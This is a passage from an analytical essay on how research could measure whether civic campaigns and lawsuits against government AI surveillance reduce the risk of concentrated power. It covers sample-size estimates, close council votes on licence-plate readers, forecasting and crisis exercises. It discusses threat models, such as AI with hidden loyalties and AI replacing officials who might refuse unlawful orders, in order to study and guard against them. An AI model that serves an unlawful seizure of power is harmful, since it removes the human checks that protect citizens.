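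Some measures only change who has too much power. Closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize control, but it might help an official do so. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly keeps the ability to switch off its systems if a government abuses them. An audit for hidden loyalties would remove that protection along with the dangerous loyalties.

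Campaigns against government AI can shift power to companies. Hadshar thinks governments that don't adopt AI will fall behind the companies they are supposed to regulate. If campaigners stop a public agency from building its own system, the agency may rent one from a supplier that keeps the data and decides what the system will refuse to do. Denver avoided some of this by keeping ownership of its licence plate data.

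## What evidence would change the answer?

Most of the numbers in that estimate were guesses, but research could replace some of them with measurements. The obvious study, which would test whether democracies with active campaign groups survive AI better than others, would take far too long.

### Why not wait for the outcome?

Suppose that 2% of democracies break down in a typical year, and that a strong civil society halves the rate to 1%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. By those standards, each of the two groups must contain this many country-years (one country observed for one year):

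n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Together the groups need about 4,600 country-years, or about 24 years of data from every country in the world. But only democracies can break down, and there are about 90 of them, so the wait would be closer to 50 years. Countries also influence their neighbours, so each adds less information than the formula assumes.

Halving the rate would be a very large effect. If cheap action cut it by only a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, each group would need about 73,000 country-years of data. Collecting enough for both groups would take about 750 years, even with every country in the world included.

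### A study for each part of the estimate

Researchers can get answers sooner by measuring the steps that lead to the outcome:

| Uncertain quantity | Possible study | Result that would raise it | Result that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the immediate win | Offer help to a random half of the towns where residents ask for it | Many more of the helped towns cancel | Both halves cancel equally often |
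| Reduction in risk from a win | Conditional forecasts and crisis exercises | Unlawful orders fail more often where the rule exists | They succeed just as often |
| Share left after substitution | Compare towns on either side of a close vote | Towns that cancelled have much less surveillance two years later | Both groups have about the same |
| Share that persists | Follow every win, and every lawsuit, for five years | Most still bind the government | Most have expired, or officials ignore them |

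A test of offering help would be the easiest to arrange. A national group that can't support every town could choose which ones to help by lottery, then compare them with the rest. If 10% of towns cancel without help and 25% cancel with it, about 100 towns in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would also show how many cancellations campaigners cause, which is hard to tell from officials' explanations.

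Cost is uncertain too. Campaigners could log their volunteers' hours, including the years of preparation behind a single crowded hearing.

### Towns that nearly decided the other way

Researchers could follow towns that held very close votes on surveillance contracts, and compare how much surveillance the towns that cancelled and the towns that kept them have after two years. Towns that cancel a contract differ from towns that keep one in other ways, perhaps by having less crime or more lawyers. Those differences matter less after a very close vote, since one councillor's change of mind would have reversed the result. In October 2026, Avon, Colorado, voted 4–3 to cancel its licence plate readers. Richmondside (2026) reported that Richmond, California, voted 4–3 that March to switch its cameras back on after the police chief had turned them off. Oklahoma City kept its cameras by 5–3, according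 to KGOU's *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback* (2026).

The vote was even closer in San Marcos, Texas, where the council split 3–3 in December 2025 on renewing with Flock, with one member recused. The tie ended the contract because the city had already sent Flock a notice of non-renewal, according to the Austin Chronicle. If the contract had renewed automatically, the same tie would have kept it. But the San Marcos Daily Record's *City declines Flock Safety renewal* reports that the council then told staff to find another supplier as fast as they could. The Institute for Justice lists San Marcos as a cancellation, although its database leaves out places that switched suppliers. Ending a study on the night of the vote would lead to the same mistake.

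If 90% of the towns that kept their contracts still have plate readers two years later, and only 60% of those that cancelled do, about 32 towns in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. Finding that many towns with close votes may be hard, because the vote counts the Institute for Justice gives are usually lopsided, and many sheriffs and police chiefs decided alone. Five of the institute's Wisconsin entries come from one joint statement, so they are closer to one decision than five. Councillors also bargain before they vote, so a 4–3 result is less random than an election decided by a few hundred ballots.

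Researchers could also compare cities whose contracts came up for renewal just before the backlash of summer 2026 with cities whose contracts came up just after. The cities signed these contracts years ago, so the timing is largely accidental. Any lasting difference between the two groups would probably be due to the backlash.

### Counting the surveillance that remains

Counting cancelled contracts isn't enough, because other cameras may stay in use or a rival supplier may provide new ones. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments still operate cameras in the city. In South Tucson, Arizona, a police commander presented systems from rival suppliers after the council voted to cancel, according to Tucson Spotlight's *South Tucson ends Flock camera contract*. Diaz (2026) reports in *Flock Safety alternatives* that privacy experts consider some replacements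 no better than Flock.

*Surveilling Surveillance* (Sheng, Yao and Goel, 2021) used computer vision to estimate the number of cameras from street-view images. The method covers both public and private cameras, but it would miss some of the most likely replacements. Axon advertises cameras that blend into streetlights and puts plate readers inside patrol cars, as 404 Media reported.

Police radio might reveal some of what the images miss. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) counted mentions of ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire, in recorded police traffic. Despite a few false positives, the counts clearly separated cities with active contracts from Los Angeles, Chicago and Saint Paul, which had none at the time. Such counts are a useful check on what police departments say, because many don't report using ShotSpotter, but they work only where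 the public can hear the radio and officers mention the tool by name.

The best measure would be what an officer can find out about a driver. If a town's cameras record 20,000 cars a day and the police keep the data for 30 days, they hold 600,000 sightings. With a new supplier, the same number of cameras and a seven-day limit, they would hold 140,000. Researchers would also need to know how many agencies can search those records, and finding out usually takes a records request.

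### Every lawsuit, including the losses

Campaign groups publicize their victories more than their defeats. Suppose 20 of 100 lawsuits succeed, and the public hears about all 20 successes but only 10 of the 80 failures. The success rate will look like 67% when it is really 20%.

A researcher could avoid this by searching court records for every suit filed against government AI in, say, 2025 and 2026, using search terms chosen in advance. Unfinished cases should stay in the count, because dropping them would remove the slowest ones and make the courts look faster than they are.

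For each case, the researcher would record when the agency began using the system, when a judge first restricted it, and how much of the planned use that order prevented. Plaintiffs can win too late to prevent anything, as happened in the suit over federal personnel records. The researcher could file records requests a year later to check whether officials complied. The estimate should rise if most orders come early enough to prevent some of the planned use and officials obey them.

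This would still not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. But many federal courts assign judges at random, so a researcher could compare suits assigned to judges who often grant interim orders with similar suits assigned to judges who rarely do. That would need far more cases than the handful described so far, perhaps including older suits over ordinary databases.

### Joining data on AI to data on democracy

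A larger study could combine data on governments' AI purchases with V-Dem's ratings of democracy and civil society to test whether democracy declines less after similar purchases where civil society was already strong. The civil society ratings would have to predate the purchases, because a government may use its new tools to weaken campaign groups. The study would also have to compare countries with similar courts.

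Nobody, including the governments themselves, has a complete list of government AI purchases. In interviews for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), one city employee believed that their city "has never purchased anything AI related", but colleagues said it had.

A complete list of contracts could also mislead. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems in different kinds of regime and found similar dangerous features, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, in both democracies and autocracies. Those features didn't depend on advanced or accurate AI. A researcher would therefore need to record how each agency uses its system and who can inspect it, which takes much longer than adding up contracts.

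The democracy ratings also have a weakness, because they rely on experts' judgement. Andrew Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examines political scientists' predictions about 69 bad events for American democracy. On average they gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened, and the experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic. If news about surveillance makes experts more pessimistic, a country's rating could fall after its government buys AI even if nothing else has changed. Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic than the others, which is some reassurance about V-Dem because it asks people who know each country. It would still be sensible to check the ratings against facts such as how many journalists are in prison.

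### Forecasting events without precedent

No government has yet replaced its officials or soldiers with AI, so there is no data on whether a rule would restrain a government that had. Researchers can instead ask forecasters for conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a president ignores the courts by 2040 if Congress requires government AI to obey the law, and the chance if Congress doesn't.

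The gap between those two answers doesn't measure the rule's effect, because a Congress able to pass such a rule is probably stronger in other ways, which would lower the risk anyway. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting the results of a randomized experiment, such as the lottery for campaign help, but no one can randomly assign an act of Congress.

Conditional forecasts may be more useful for choosing what to watch. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk for near-term questions whose answers would be most informative about a distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the army will deploy robots under the president's personal control by 2030. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't, which makes 10% overall (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). The deployment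 is worth watching because her forecast would triple if it happened and halve if it didn't.

Forecasters' record is mixed. Little found that the squared error of individual predictions was only 13% lower than that of giving every event a 50% chance. Taking the median of all the experts' predictions and correcting for their pessimism raised the improvement to 57%. He seems to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The correction improved the forecast for at least one later event. It lowered the predicted chance that the Senate would remove its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%, and she kept her job.

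Forecasts about AI have been worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had no clear connection with their views about long-term risks, so it is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 to trust.

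### Rehearsing a crisis

In a crisis exercise, people play the president, generals, judges and campaigners, and respond to one another's moves. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank at New York University, ran five in May and June 2024 with 175 participants, many of them former senior officials. Each was based on a scenario in which an authoritarian president took office in 2025.

The opposition's lawsuits were too slow, and prosecutors who resigned over false charges were easy to replace. The military resisted more effectively. When the president ordered troops into the cities, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what the mission was and when soldiers could use force, rather than refusing. The president fired him and then another general, but gave up on calling out the National Guard in every state, and the officers headed off talk of lethal measures.

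The Brennan Center also concluded that no president could find enough people both loyal and experienced to fill the thousands of posts his plans required. AI might remove that limit. A useful study would run the same exercise in two versions, one with today's workforce and one with AI that can do the work of any official who quits. If the president succeeded equally often in both, the danger from automation would look smaller. Researchers could then add a rule, such as one requiring government AI to refuse illegal orders, and see whether the players find a way around it.

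Role-playing has predicted real decisions fairly well. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), students acted out eight real conflicts, and their decisions matched the actual ones 62% of the time. Students who simply thought about the conflicts were right 32% of the time, and experts in game theory 31%. None of the conflicts involved an automated government. Some of the Brennan Center players' moves also came true, including the dismissal of inspectors general, but the organisers had based the president's role on Donald Trump's stated promises, so this is weak evidence about the method.

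Chance is a bigger problem, since dice rolls determined whether troops and protesters would clash violently in one game. If the president won 40% of games with human staff and 70% with AI, detecting that difference would take about 42 games of each version, or almost 3,000 players at the Brennan Center's 35 per game. Researchers would need much smaller games. A few large exercises are better for finding gaps in the law, such as whether city police could stop federal marshals from rounding up people who couldn't prove their legal status.

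### How much should one result change a belief?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that cheap action has a large effect on concentrated power. The study of close votes then finds that towns which cancelled still have much less surveillance. Suppose this result had a 60% chance of appearing if cheap action has a large effect, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. It is three times likelier in the first case, so the odds triple:

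(20 ÷ 80) × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%

The belief more than doubles but stays below 50%. If the study had found that surveillance returned, which has a 40% chance if the belief is true and an 80% chance if it is false, the odds would halve and the belief would fall to about 11%. Writing down these chances before seeing the result makes it harder for people using the study to dismiss a disappointing finding as uninformative.

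A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the estimate from 43% to 69%. Another study of the same towns would raise it much less. A study of lawsuits or a trial of campaign help would be better because it could fail for different reasons.

### Early signs worth tracking

Some changes would show that people are losing their ability to check a government well before a democracy breaks down. Researchers could track these every year:

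- how many police officers, analysts and caseworkers an agency employs for each thousand searches, arrests or benefit decisions;
- how often an official's refusal or objection stops, delays or narrows an order;
- how many people have to approve a search of a sensitive database;
- how often a records request about AI produces a usable log;
- how many court orders agencies obey by the deadline.

Cutting the staff needed for a task matters more when an agency automates decisions about whom to audit, arrest or deport, because staff might have refused to carry out those decisions. A tax office that sends refunds with half the people has become more efficient, and nobody there was likely to refuse that work. Police recruitment fell in China after forces bought facial recognition, and similar figures for other countries would show whether this is common.

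Refusals are the most important sign and the hardest to count, because an official who quietly ignores an instruction leaves no record. Anonymous annual surveys could ask officials whether they had objected to an order and what happened next. A fall in refusals could mean that governments were giving fewer bad orders, or that nobody was left to object. Researchers could tell these apart by checking whether any official had objected to orders that courts later found unlawful. This would miss some successful refusals, because orders that were stopped completely would rarely reach a court. But if officials had objected to half of the unlawful orders in 2027 and to hardly any by 2032, the remaining checks on government power would be at risk.
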